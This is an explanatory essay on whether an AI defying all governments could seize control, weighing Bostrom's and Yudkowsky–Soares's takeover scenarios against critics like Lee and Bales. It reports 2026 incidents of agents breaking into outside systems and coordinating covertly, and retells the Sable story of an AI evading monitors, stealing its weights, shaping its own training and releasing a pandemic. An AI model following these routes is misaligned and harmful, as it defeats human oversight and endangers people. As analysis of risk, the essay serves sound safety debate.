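# Whether an AI that ignores every government could take control of the world, and what would still limit it

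## What it means for an AI to ignore governments and to take control

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain lasting power to decide what happens in the world against human wishes. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) recounts that the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and that within a decade fellow mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives. After AI systems from several companies broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing that September titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Chris Painter, president of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, urged policymakers to work from reliable information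 about what AI systems have actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

The AI systems discussed here are mostly agents, which pursue a task over many steps and use tools such as a web browser or command line. The question is how much one of them would gain if it obeyed no state's laws, orders or officials.

### Disobeying, evading and defeating the law

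Ignoring a government means less than it may seem, because it can mean disobeying the law, evading its enforcement, or defeating its enforcement. A shoplifter disobeys the law. A fugitive who lives for twenty years under a false name evades enforcement. A rebel army that holds a province against the national army defeats enforcement. Many people are in prison because they disobeyed the law but could neither evade nor defeat its enforcement.

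Strictly speaking, an AI cannot yet break the law. As *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out, legislators address their commands to human beings. An AI is in much the same position as an animal, which can act but cannot commit an offence. The paper proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents, without granting them rights, and requiring developers to build "law-following AIs" that refuse illegal actions even when their owners order them. Developers would not have to translate statutes into computer code, since current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language. The proposal does not require agents to obey every by-law. It focuses on the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and leaves open how much legal risk an agent might take.

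They call the opposite an "AI henchman". A henchman is loyal to its principal, the person who gives it instructions, and obeys the law only to avoid the consequences of breaking it. It breaks a law when doing so serves the principal and it is likely to get away with it. It avoids offences that are easy to detect and trace, like a drug smuggler who obeys the traffic laws. So an AI could disregard the law completely and still look law-abiding on most days, because it would break laws only where detection was unlikely.

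An AI that ignored every government would be something like a henchman without a boss. It would lack one source of restraint, because much of a henchman's caution comes from the damages and disgrace its boss would suffer. But it could still lose its hardware, accounts and perhaps human helpers, so it would have its own reasons to obey most laws most of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues most fear a different case, in which a government staffs its offices with AI henchmen that would ignore the law and obey officials perfectly.

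An AI can disobey without rejecting all authority. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the real internet. How far this excuses the models is in dispute. According to a critic's list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later walked the letter back. Under either explanation, the models entered computers they had no right to enter.

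Evasion is harder, and so far AI systems have been poor at it. Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that the agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning and in system logs. In one OpenAI case, an automatic monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes, a person began a review three minutes later, and the company ended the run two and a half hours after that. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take some comfort from the fact that the public learned of "rogue" agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces.

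This is only partly reassuring, because an intrusion can go unnoticed for months if nobody looks in the right place, regardless of the intruder's skill. One of Anthropic's four incidents dates from January 2026, but the company did not find it until August. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 test transcripts, missed it; a later one covered about 481 million. Rein adds that logs help only as long as an agent cannot tamper with them.

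Disobeying or evading rules does not give an AI the strength to defeat enforcement. When someone at OpenAI ended that run, the company had successfully enforced its own rules. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the US research institute RAND, gives a sense of what defeating enforcement would take. The AI it posits as a threat to human existence is deeply integrated with key systems, can affect the physical world as well as computers, and can survive and function without human maintainers.

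Time connects the three, though. Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. An AI that stayed hidden long enough might use the time to become strong.

### Force and services

Governments influence people by using force and by supplying services, and they would influence an AI in the same ways. Police can seize servers, order a company to disconnect a customer, and arrest anyone who helps the AI. The services are chiefly property, money, enforceable contracts and public order. People who imagine an AI ignoring governments tend to think of the force and overlook the services. O'Keefe and colleagues cover both roles when they describe law as "structuring, coordinating, and constraining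 human conduct".

An AI that ignored every government would be in a position similar to that of an outlaw under medieval English law. An outlaw owed the courts nothing further, but he also lost their protection, so others could take his goods and he could not sue to get them back. He was worse off as a result, and there is little reason to expect an AI to fare better.

An AI that rejected the whole legal order would still depend on it to keep running. Its data centre stands on land that somebody owns because courts uphold the title, and a utility sells it electricity under a contract. Technicians replace failed parts because their wages will buy food and the roads are safe enough to drive on. The AI might steal money, but dollars are worth having only where banks and courts uphold their value. It might replace contracts with threats or fraud, but it would then have to enforce its own bargains.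 It could also borrow the legal standing of a human accomplice, meaning the legal recognition that lets a person or company own things and sue, but the police can arrest the accomplice.

Withholding services can be a way to enforce the law. The tools O'Keefe and colleagues consider include nullification rules, which would deny legal effect to what a lawless agent does, and technical mechanisms to keep AI henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure.

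The two channels would probably weaken at different rates. Governments use force against an AI by acting on people and equipment in particular places, which would be harder if the AI were spread across many countries, some of them on bad terms with one another. The AI would still depend on services, because each machine would be in a territory where somebody had to keep order and supply electricity. It could end that dependence only by providing the order, power and repairs itself, and by then it would have begun to replace governments instead of ignoring them.

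### Rogue AI, loss of control and five outcomes

Journalists use "rogue" loosely. ABC News says an AI agent goes rogue when it takes action beyond its assigned task, and by that measure many already have. RAND's definitions are stricter. Vermeer defines a loss-of-control event as one in which a system does things that neither its developers nor its users intended, and does them "outside human control". A rogue AI is the system responsible for such an event. Somani and colleagues define loss of control as a situation where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. A stolen model that a criminal uses against a bank is therefore not a rogue AI, because it is doing what its user intends.

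Such an event can be small and short. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and the agents did not go on to rule anything. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts a narrower definition from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment backed by many governments. That definition also considers how hard it would be to regain control, which matters a great deal for the question of world control. In what follows, a rogue AI is one acting outside the control of its developer, its users and any government.

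Such an AI might cause several different outcomes, which people often confuse. The mildest is severe damage, such as a long blackout, a financial crash or perhaps a war, from which societies recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines the graver outcomes. A collapse of civilisation is a large and persistent decline in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that keep global civilisation going. It can last for centuries, but it is irreversible only if the survivors permanently lose the ability to rebuild. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count as extinction. Disempowerment leaves people alive, possibly healthy and prosperous, but without meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. If it is permanent, they also have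 no realistic way to regain that influence.

Their list of endpoints omits rule over a living society, which is closest to what most people mean by control of the world. Under such rule, an AI makes the decisions, and people and institutions carry them out month after month. Lasting rule of this kind would disempower humanity, but humanity could also be disempowered without a ruler if people lost their influence to many interconnected automated systems.

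Evidence for one of these outcomes is weak evidence for the others, and sometimes counts against them. Proof that an AI could black out a continent would show that it could do great damage. It would not show that the AI could cause extinction, because people are scattered across the earth and some depend very little on electricity. Nor would it show that the AI could rule, since that would require farms, ports and ministries to keep working and the people in them to comply. An AI that wrecked the grid would make society harder to govern and leave less electricity for itself. Disempowerment may not require an attack at all. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a path on which people delegate one decision after another, each time for good reasons, until the institutions through which they could change course no longer work.

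The paper also expresses the point as a probability. Let *p* be the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and *Q* the chance, given that catastrophe, of avoiding every permanent outcome (extinction, irreversible collapse, lasting disempowerment). The chance of a catastrophe that ends in a permanent outcome is then *p* × (1 − *Q*). The paper gives no figures, but a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of avoiding the permanent outcomes, for example, would give 0.5%. The total risk also includes the chance of a permanent outcome with no catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment. Two people could estimate the same total but want quite different precautions, if one worried only about disasters and the other only about delegation.

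### Where AI stood in late 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. That would be an extraordinary event, but it remains to be shown whether it would lead to any of the graver outcomes.

The month before, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (roughly, an AI's pursuit of aims that its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right. They based this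 mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was light and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it redacted nothing.

If the risk is low because models have limited capabilities, it stays low only while those limits last. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cautions that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"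 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Three views and six questions

People hold broadly three views on whether a more capable successor could take control. Some think it could, given enough intelligence or enough copies of a capable AI working together. Others answer that intelligence achieves nothing without machines, people and time. A third view is that the outcome depends on what people hand over to AI systems first, perhaps long before any of them disobeys.

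They disagree on six questions. Could a rogue AI keep running on computers outside its developer's control? Could governments shut it down? Could it obtain money and human help without legal standing? Could it do worldwide damage, and would that bring it closer to taking control? Could it run power, chip production and factories without people? Would rival AIs, or its own interests, restrain it?

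## The view that enough intelligence, or enough copies, would suffice

People who hold this view accept that governments control the police, the land under the data centres and most of the power supply, but they think a capable enough or numerous enough opponent would find a way around all of it. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out and then criticises the premise that AI systems would gather power and resources more easily than people do because they would be far more intelligent.

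### Bostrom's takeover scenario

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this view at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His key term is "decisive strategic advantage", which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as enough superiority for an agent to achieve complete world domination. The advantage is relative to the opposition, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might be of little use today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, because a ruler has to be safe from later attacks. An AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself would not have had a decisive strategic advantage.

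Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that could take an AI that far: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Katja Grace explains in her reading guide *Superintelligence 8* (2014) that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with the hacking superpower, for example, would outclass all the world's security engineers and their software combined.

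That definition already contains much of the conclusion. If an AI can by definition out-hack every government at once, it follows that governments could not keep it out of their computers. The claim that any AI would come to have this ability still needs an argument, and Bostrom's scenario is largely an account of how one might.

The scenario has four stages. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI", which depends on their help but gets steadily better at improving itself. In the second, the AI does most of that work, and each improvement makes the next one easier. This leads to an intelligence explosion, in which the AI may gain whatever superpowers it lacked. In the third, it prepares in secret by forming a robust long-term plan, pretending to be friendly, and escaping from human control if it needs to. In the fourth, it is strong enough to carry out the plan openly. A government could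 easily intervene in the first stage, but by the third it would see nothing to act on, and by the fourth it would be too late to intervene.

Bostrom suggests methods the AI might use, such as molecular manufacturing (building things atom by atom), but his case does not depend on any of them. He assumes only that the AI would not choose a plan so stupid that people today could see how it must fail. Finding a flaw in one plan therefore does not refute the scenario, since a better planner would have seen the flaw and chosen another plan. This reply is fair up to a point, but someone could give it even if no workable plan existed, so it cannot show that one does.

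Another objection is that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not use them to rule the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's answer that many of the things that hold people back in such a position would not hold back an AI. For example, most people would refuse to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI that valued each extra unit of resources as much as the last would have no such reluctance.

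The second stage looks less remote now than it did in 2014. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Whether such automation could keep speeding up AI progress depends largely on *r*, the returns to research effort. If AI did all the research, better software would amount to a larger research workforce, which would improve the software further, but each advance would be harder to find than the last. Progress would speed up for as long as *r* stayed above 1, but would fade if *r* were below 1 because the growing difficulty would outweigh the gains from the larger workforce.

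Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But the estimates come from limited data, and there could be other bottlenecks, because experiments need computing power and a large training run can take three months or more. The productivity gains so far are also below the level that would set off an explosion, though Chan and colleagues think newer systems are approaching it.

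### Winning by means nobody can foresee

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, make the case more confidently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguish between easy and hard predictions. Someone playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, cannot predict its moves. But "That you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call", they write in a passage quoted in SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the same would be true of a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence, an AI better than every human at almost every mental task.

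*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book for the legal site Lawfare, summarizes the book's reasons. Computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, so an AI might think thousands of times faster than a person. It could copy itself in minutes and remember much more than a person can. It could also draw on science that nobody has yet discovered, and humanity would then be like a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army, without knowing what to prepare for.

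Even some critics of the book accept this step. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, compares human plans for containing a superintelligence to five-year-olds' schemes against their parents. Small children lack the experience to guess which clues will give them away. The reviewer doubts other parts of the case, such as the claim that companies will build a general superintelligence with long-term goals.

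Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to governments on a page of the book's website, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*. They expect little from making DNA laboratories screen their orders or from trying to secure the internet. A laboratory in another country might fill a suspicious order for a high enough price, and US regulators have struggled even to close known holes in the American telephone network. An AI clever enough to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would itself be dangerous. If people left the AI any channel for doing good, it could also use that channel to do harm. Even if people closed every known channel, Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would most likely find one "that we can't anticipate today".

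They want an international treaty under which states would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. They think governments have a great deal of power to prevent a superintelligence from being built, but would have almost none over it afterwards.

### The story of Sable

The middle part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, which the company Galvanic has just finished training. Sable has a long-term memory, reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, and performs better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI models) for sixteen hours to work on difficult mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis.

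Galvanic has trained its models not to try to escape and has safeguards meant to detect reasoning about escape. During the night, Sable's reasoning changes so much that the safeguards no longer detect it. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't, because a proof would attract attention. It solves some lesser problems in a way that will influence the training Galvanic bases on the night's work, so that later copies will share its plan.

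Days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. The copies on the customers' networks begin to cooperate. They steal Sable's weights and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 GPUs obtained by theft, fraud or blackmail. Sable does not yet make itself much more intelligent, because retraining might change its goals and it does not know how to prevent that. It breaks into Galvanic and replaces the company's next public model, Sable-mini, with one of its own design. Over the next five months it earns and steals money, befriends lonely people, gains access to robots and biological laboratories, and sabotages rival AI projects. It cannot reach some military laboratories because their networks are cut off from the internet.

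Sable then causes a pandemic, in which a mild illness leads to cancer about a month later. It does not try to kill everyone, because it still needs people to keep the power stations and data centres running. Only Sable-mini can design treatments fast enough, so the world devotes every GPU to it. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity has died, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. Robots take over the jobs of the dead. Three years after its training, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself without losing its goals. It rapidly becomes a superintelligence, invents molecular manufacturing and has no further use for people. It either kills them or they die as a side effect of its industry.

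Governments miss several chances to stop this. They have no meaningful rules on AI, so nobody outside Galvanic has to approve the overnight run or test Sable before its release. Intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers. When the pandemic starts, the authorities arrest a researcher, and nobody suspects an autonomous AI.

The cyberattacks are probably the last chance to stop Sable without great harm. At that point Sable's independent base is only 2,000 GPUs, and people still run everything it depends on. After the outbreak, a government that shut down Sable-mini would be leaving its own patients to die.

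Kraus finds it implausible that a world whose AI has reached Sable's level would be this blind. Events in 2026 partly support his view, since the US Senate held a hearing within months of the first publicised break-ins by AI agents. But Anthropic took from January to August to discover one of its own incidents, which is longer than the five months or so between Sable's release and the pandemic.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander objects to a different part of the story, the technique that makes Sable cleverer on more machines, which he calls a "deus ex machina". He sees it as an extra assumption that turns a gradual process, with many competing AIs, into one where a single AI becomes dangerous overnight. But the plot may not need it. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the makers of a video version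 removed the technique. Their Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, like a scaled-up version of current models.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to such criticism that they chose one route among many, and that their case rests on their general arguments, not the details of the story. They suggest that unpersuaded readers try writing an equally detailed story with a happy ending. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they add that they deliberately made events slow and easy to follow.

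Even so, the story gives their opponents some support, because Sable depends on human labour for three years and has to avoid discovery for much of that time. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that this is a slow version, a faster AI might escape both constraints. It would need a way to get power, repairs and chips without people, and their argument relies on molecular manufacturing for this.

### The argument from numbers

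Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a case in 2022 that does not need a superintelligence. He supposed only that an AI could do whatever a skilled person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system would take vastly more calculation than running it, so whoever had trained one could afford to run an enormous number of copies. The sum is

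copies running for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per second per copy × 31.5 million seconds).

Karnofsky adapted his inputs from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, assuming that the AI would arrive around 2036. He used 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each copy, or about 3.15 × 10²¹ a year. The operations needed for training would therefore be enough to run about 320 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

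The number of copies depends heavily on the inputs. Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run a copy was a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and with the central estimate the total falls to 32 million. The formula also spreads the training compute over a year. If the developer's machines had finished the training in 90 days, they could run about 1.3 billion copies at once, using Karnofsky's figure.

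Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer could generate about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day with existing hardware, and that a top researcher's daily work would take about 500,000. That would be enough for the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, assuming that AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers how many artificial minds could be active at once using only 0.01% or 0.1% of the world's AI compute. Its intermediate results for 2030 range from about 60,000 to 400 million.

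| Basis of the estimate | Copies or minds running at once |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's inputs, spread over a year | 320 million |
| The same, with ten times the running cost | 32 million |
| Karnofsky's inputs, on machines that did the training in 90 days | 1.3 billion |
| Chan and colleagues, one developer's present compute | 20 million (2 to 200 million) |
| *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, 0.01% to 0.1% of compute in 2030 | 60,000 to 400 million |

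Even the lower figures in the table would amount to a formidable workforce. But most of these estimates assume control of all of a developer's machines, and a rogue AI would have only what it could steal, rent or secretly use. Sable's 2,000 GPUs are 1% of the number it had on its first night. On Chan and colleagues' central figure, 1% of a developer's compute would support 200,000 researchers, a workforce closer in size to a large company's than a country's. So the argument from numbers depends on how much hardware the AI could get and keep.

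Karnofsky anticipated the objection that people could switch off the servers. He thought the AIs would need a "headquarters", a property where they could run without being shut down. They might recruit people to rent one, or keep using a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. The headquarters could then grow until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

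He also considered a world that had deliberately kept the number of AIs low. A single escaped AI would find plenty of idle computing power to rent there and little competition for it. Both cases are little more than sketches, and both assume that the AI could find human helpers and hide a great deal of activity.

The argument also assumes that the copies would work together, and there is a little evidence that they might. According to Chan and colleagues, in the incident that ended with the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board. Copies with different tasks or training might compete instead.

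Doubling the number of workers also does not double what they achieve. Chan and colleagues note that extra researchers duplicate one another's efforts and that some research is hard to split up. Copies of a single model would probably duplicate even more work, since they would tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

### What chimpanzees and chess can show

Bostrom and his successors rely on a comparison with other animals. Human brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive largely because people let them. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about thresholds, using the example of a nuclear reaction that dies out if each neutron leads to 0.98 more on average but explodes if it leads to 1.02.

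The comparison does show that a modest difference in mental ability can eventually produce an overwhelming difference in power, and that the weaker side may never understand how it lost.

Intelligence alone may not explain human power. In a discussion question in *Superintelligence 8*, Grace asks why we should credit general intelligence rather than the more specific human skill of storing and passing on information. A person alone in a forest with a troop of chimpanzees would have no great advantage over them. Human power came from large populations that accumulated tools and knowledge over many thousands of years.

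A new AI model starts with much of what humanity has written down, so it would not need to spend thousands of years accumulating that knowledge, and its copies can exchange information far faster than people can. But early humans did not depend on chimpanzees for food or shelter, and no chimpanzee could inspect a human brain or turn it off. An AI would begin on machines that its opponents owned, inside an economy that they ran.

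The chess comparison has a similar gap. People can safely predict that Stockfish will win because it has won many games from the same starting position under the same rules, and their inability to predict its moves adds nothing to that confidence. The starting position also matters, since a player with only a king left cannot checkmate anyone, however well they play. Being unable to foresee how an AI would win therefore does not show that it is harmless, but it is not evidence that a winning plan exists either.

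A better argument from Yudkowsky and Soares is that the world offers far more options than a chessboard. In *Resources for Part II* they write that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, "because many paths lead to the same destination". If an AI had 50 independent plans, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

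The argument depends mostly on the plans being independent. If every plan required the AI to keep its hardware running without human help, and the chance of that was only 20%, the chance that at least one plan succeeded could not exceed 20%, however many plans there were. A failed attempt might also alert people and ruin the remaining plans. A comparison with chess can't show whether the plans share a requirement like the hardware one, because that depends on facts about electricity, chips, money and human helpers.

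In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the whole case is untestable. They also reject the idea that AI will pass abruptly from too weak to resist its makers to strong enough to kill everyone. Microsoft, they point out, is in between, since nobody could easily shut it down and it could not easily take over the world. If AI systems spend years in that middle range, they argue, people will see problems and correct them, as they have with earlier models.

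Yudkowsky and Soares reply by comparing AI to captive dragons, which would one day be fully grown and roast their captors whether they grew up quickly or slowly. They also say their argument does not require a sudden jump in ability. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows how dragons grow, whereas people have already made AI models more controllable by releasing them and fixing what went wrong.

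Slow growth helps governments if what they see along the way is informative. It may not be, because an AI in Bostrom's third stage, covert preparation, would behave well for as long as it was weak. Researchers can investigate this worry by checking whether present models behave differently when the situation suggests that nobody is watching.

### From an AI's power to humanity's loss of it

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, argues that even if an AI acquired enormous power, people would not necessarily lose theirs. By power he means roughly what helps an agent pursue a wide range of goals, such as money or useful technology. He thinks writers on takeover have concentrated on whether AI might gain such power and neglected whether this would disempower humans. He distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment.

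Domination is illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach's power over a team is not domination, because the team has agreed to it. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation.

An AI could have great economic or military power without actively ruling people. If it owned a tenth of the world's companies, most people might still be able to live as they do now, and their parliaments might still be able to legislate. If AI systems controlled the main military and economic systems, Bales thinks they would plausibly dominate people in one sense even if they never gave an order, because they could give one at any time.

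He concludes that AI could disempower humanity in several ways, but that the most radical forms would require AI to become extremely powerful, and the case for expecting that is still speculative. He accepts that people should take the possibility seriously. Kraus takes a similar position on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he says leaves three questions unsettled: how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one.

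Kraus observes that "intelligence is not the same as power" and sees each obstacle in Sable's path as one that people could strengthen. AI companies could guard their weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could monitor the more capable ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would get past all of these. They have much less reason to be sure that an AI only somewhat more capable than people would do so, and Sable is at that level for its first three years.

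## The view that intelligence is not enough without machines, people and time

Some people who reject the takeover scenario accept most of what it assumes about intelligence. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds it "entirely plausible" that AI systems will learn to improve their own code, and he sees no reason they would stop at the human level. But he doubts that this intelligence would give them power. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, a May 2023 article for his newsletter Understanding AI, he argued that nobody can control the world without workers, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. He called this position "physicalism". He thinks governments and companies should worry less about giving a superintelligence the right goals and more about keeping people in charge of power plants, factories and weapons.

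### Szilard and the bomb

Lee's main example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a new and very powerful kind of bomb. Instead of trying to build one himself, he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. The Manhattan Project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars. When the first bombs were ready in 1945, President Truman decided how to use them. Szilard tried to influence that decision with a petition that July, but failed.

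*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee's 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing to the example. All three men helped the Allies win the war, but none gained much political power. Roosevelt and Churchill knew far less physics and mathematics, but they commanded the resources to enrich uranium and intercept German messages.

Szilard's example shows that someone can have a decisive idea and still have no control over what others do with it. It is weaker evidence about an AI that is trying to seize power, because Szilard was one man and wasn't trying to do that. On Chan and colleagues' central estimate, an AI running on 1% of a leading developer's hardware could do the work of 200,000 researchers, which is more people than the Manhattan Project employed at its peak. But most of the project's workers built and ran enormous plants, which copies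 of an AI model could not have done.

Lee sees the same obstacle in Bostrom's proposals. He was surprised that *Superintelligence* spends less than three pages on how a takeover might concretely work. One of its two suggestions is self-replicating biotechnology or nanotechnology. A major scientific review concluded in 2006 that the feasibility of molecular manufacturing "cannot be reliably predicted", and Lee knows of no meaningful progress since. The closest existing technology is chip manufacturing, where some features are only a few atoms wide and a single factory costs billions of dollars. If tiny assembling machines are possible at all, Lee expects the first ones to need skilled engineers, capital and large laboratories, as the atomic bomb did. An AI would find it hard to arrange all that, and even harder to keep it secret and under its control.

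An AI would need human help to take over, and Lee doubts that it could get the right kind. It might trick gullible people into sending it money or confidential information. But taking over would require co-conspirators who would work for months or years and hide what they were doing from their friends and families. People give that sort of loyalty to those they have known for a long time and met in person.

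The Manhattan Project is an awkward example for this part of his case, because most of its workers came for the wages and did not know they were helping to make a bomb. An AI's helpers could be just as ignorant of what they were building. But the project's workers knew and mostly trusted their employer, the US government, which could fence off whole towns, read the mail and prosecute anyone who talked. An AI that defied governments would have to keep an equally large secret without those powers.

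Lee also argues that electricity and the internet depend on large staffs who constantly fix things, though both seem automatic to customers. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, he writes, the internet would quickly stop working, and so would any superintelligence connected to it. In *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, SE Gyges (2026) makes the same argument about present models, which need electricity, hardware and maintenance from people at all hours. Gyges would begin to worry about an AI that could get its own power, spare parts and guarded warehouse, but thinks nothing like that is close.

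This is a strong objection to any plan that starts by killing everyone, but a weaker one against an AI that means to rule people or hide among them. Technicians will keep replacing broken servers as long as somebody pays them, even if they don't know what the servers are running. Sable keeps most people alive for this reason. The technicians also can't use their position against an AI unless they know it is there and which machines it is on.

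### What specialists have that a model lacks

Lee imagines sending a modern person back 100,000 years to live near a tribe of Neanderthals. Even an expert on modern weapons would starve, or the Neanderthals would kill him, long before he could make a gun. Lee argues that people became powerful by forming larger and more complex societies. Once a few civilisations could support full-time miners and metalworkers, they had better tools than their neighbours, and the division of labour has increased ever since. Lee quotes the entrepreneur Anton Troynikov, who says that modern industry needs machines of every size from an oil refinery down to an electron microscope, and that "every one of those tools relies on another layer of tools below them".

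This applies only partly to an AI. Specialists have knowledge that nobody else has time to acquire, and a model trained on their writings is in a much better position to use it than the time traveller. But even a model that knew everything in print about smelting would lack the specialists' equipment, their manual skill, and the know-how they never wrote down, such as how a particular machine behaves on a humid day.

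Transformer's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* describes intelligence and physical capacity as what economists would call complements. Each makes the other more valuable, but neither can replace the other. A building firm with ten thousand architects and one bricklayer, for example, would gain very little from another ten thousand architects. Similarly, smarter software can run a production line very well, but the factory still needs better robots and assembly equipment, and their capabilities do not double every six months.

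The usual answer is that an AI can get people to do physical work for it. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a powerful AI that has no body but can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions through the same interfaces a remote worker uses. This is a fair reply to the claim that an AI without a body could do nothing in the physical world, but it makes the AI's reach depend on who will follow its instructions. A model working for a pharmaceutical company can use the company's laboratories openly, while a rogue one has to pay for such access, steal it or lie to get it.

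### Secret plans with many steps

Plotting in secret also uses computing power. If two models are equally able but one uses half of its computation to plot against its owners, that model will be slower or worse at its assigned work. The developer will probably keep the other one, or start asking why this one is so slow. Some critics conclude that training tends to eliminate models that scheme.

The argument works well against plots that need a lot of computation, such as designing an entirely new technology. It is much weaker against a model that intends to behave well until a good opportunity comes along, because that model hardly needs to think about its plan in the meantime. Once companies are running millions of copies, they might also mistake a 1% loss of computing power for ordinary inefficiency.

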